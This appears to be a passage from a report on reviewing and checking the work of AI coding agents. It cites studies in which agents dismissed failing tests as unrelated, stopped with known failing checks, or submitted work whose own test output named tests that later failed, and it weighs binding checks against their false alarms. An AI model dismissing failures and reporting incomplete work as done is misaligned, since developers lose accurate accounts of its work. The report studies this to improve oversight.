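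Having a different model review the work may catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But one review from each model did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

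### Results that the agent ignores

A check that finds an error doesn't help if the agent disregards it. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build a series of extensions on their own earlier code. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages. The agents dismissed 321 of those failures as unrelated or already present, and confirmed this on the starting code in only 23 cases. A failure that the agent repaired would usually not be the last result, so this dismissal rate of about seven in eight can't be extended to all test failures.

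Other studies found similar behaviour. In 26% of the failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents named failing checks or missing features in their final reports and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. In at least 43 of 300 failed submissions in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent's own test output had included the name of a test that later failed in grading.

A developer can make a check's result binding. The system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) records a mathematical statement about a program as proved only if every check in the harness passes. Otherwise, it returns the verifier's error to the agent, which can't override the failed check. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the automatic tests never block a submission, so the agent can submit work that fails them.

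Binding checks need to be accurate because a false alarm stops correct work. In *FeatureArc*, 45.2% of the stages that ended with one of the agent's tests failing still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, so blocking every such stage would have rejected a lot of good code. A proof checker rarely has this problem, and a comparison of two payment records shouldn't either. But if check B wrongly flagged 1% of correct records, making it binding would hold up about 10 correct payments per 1,000 to stop 9 wrong ones.
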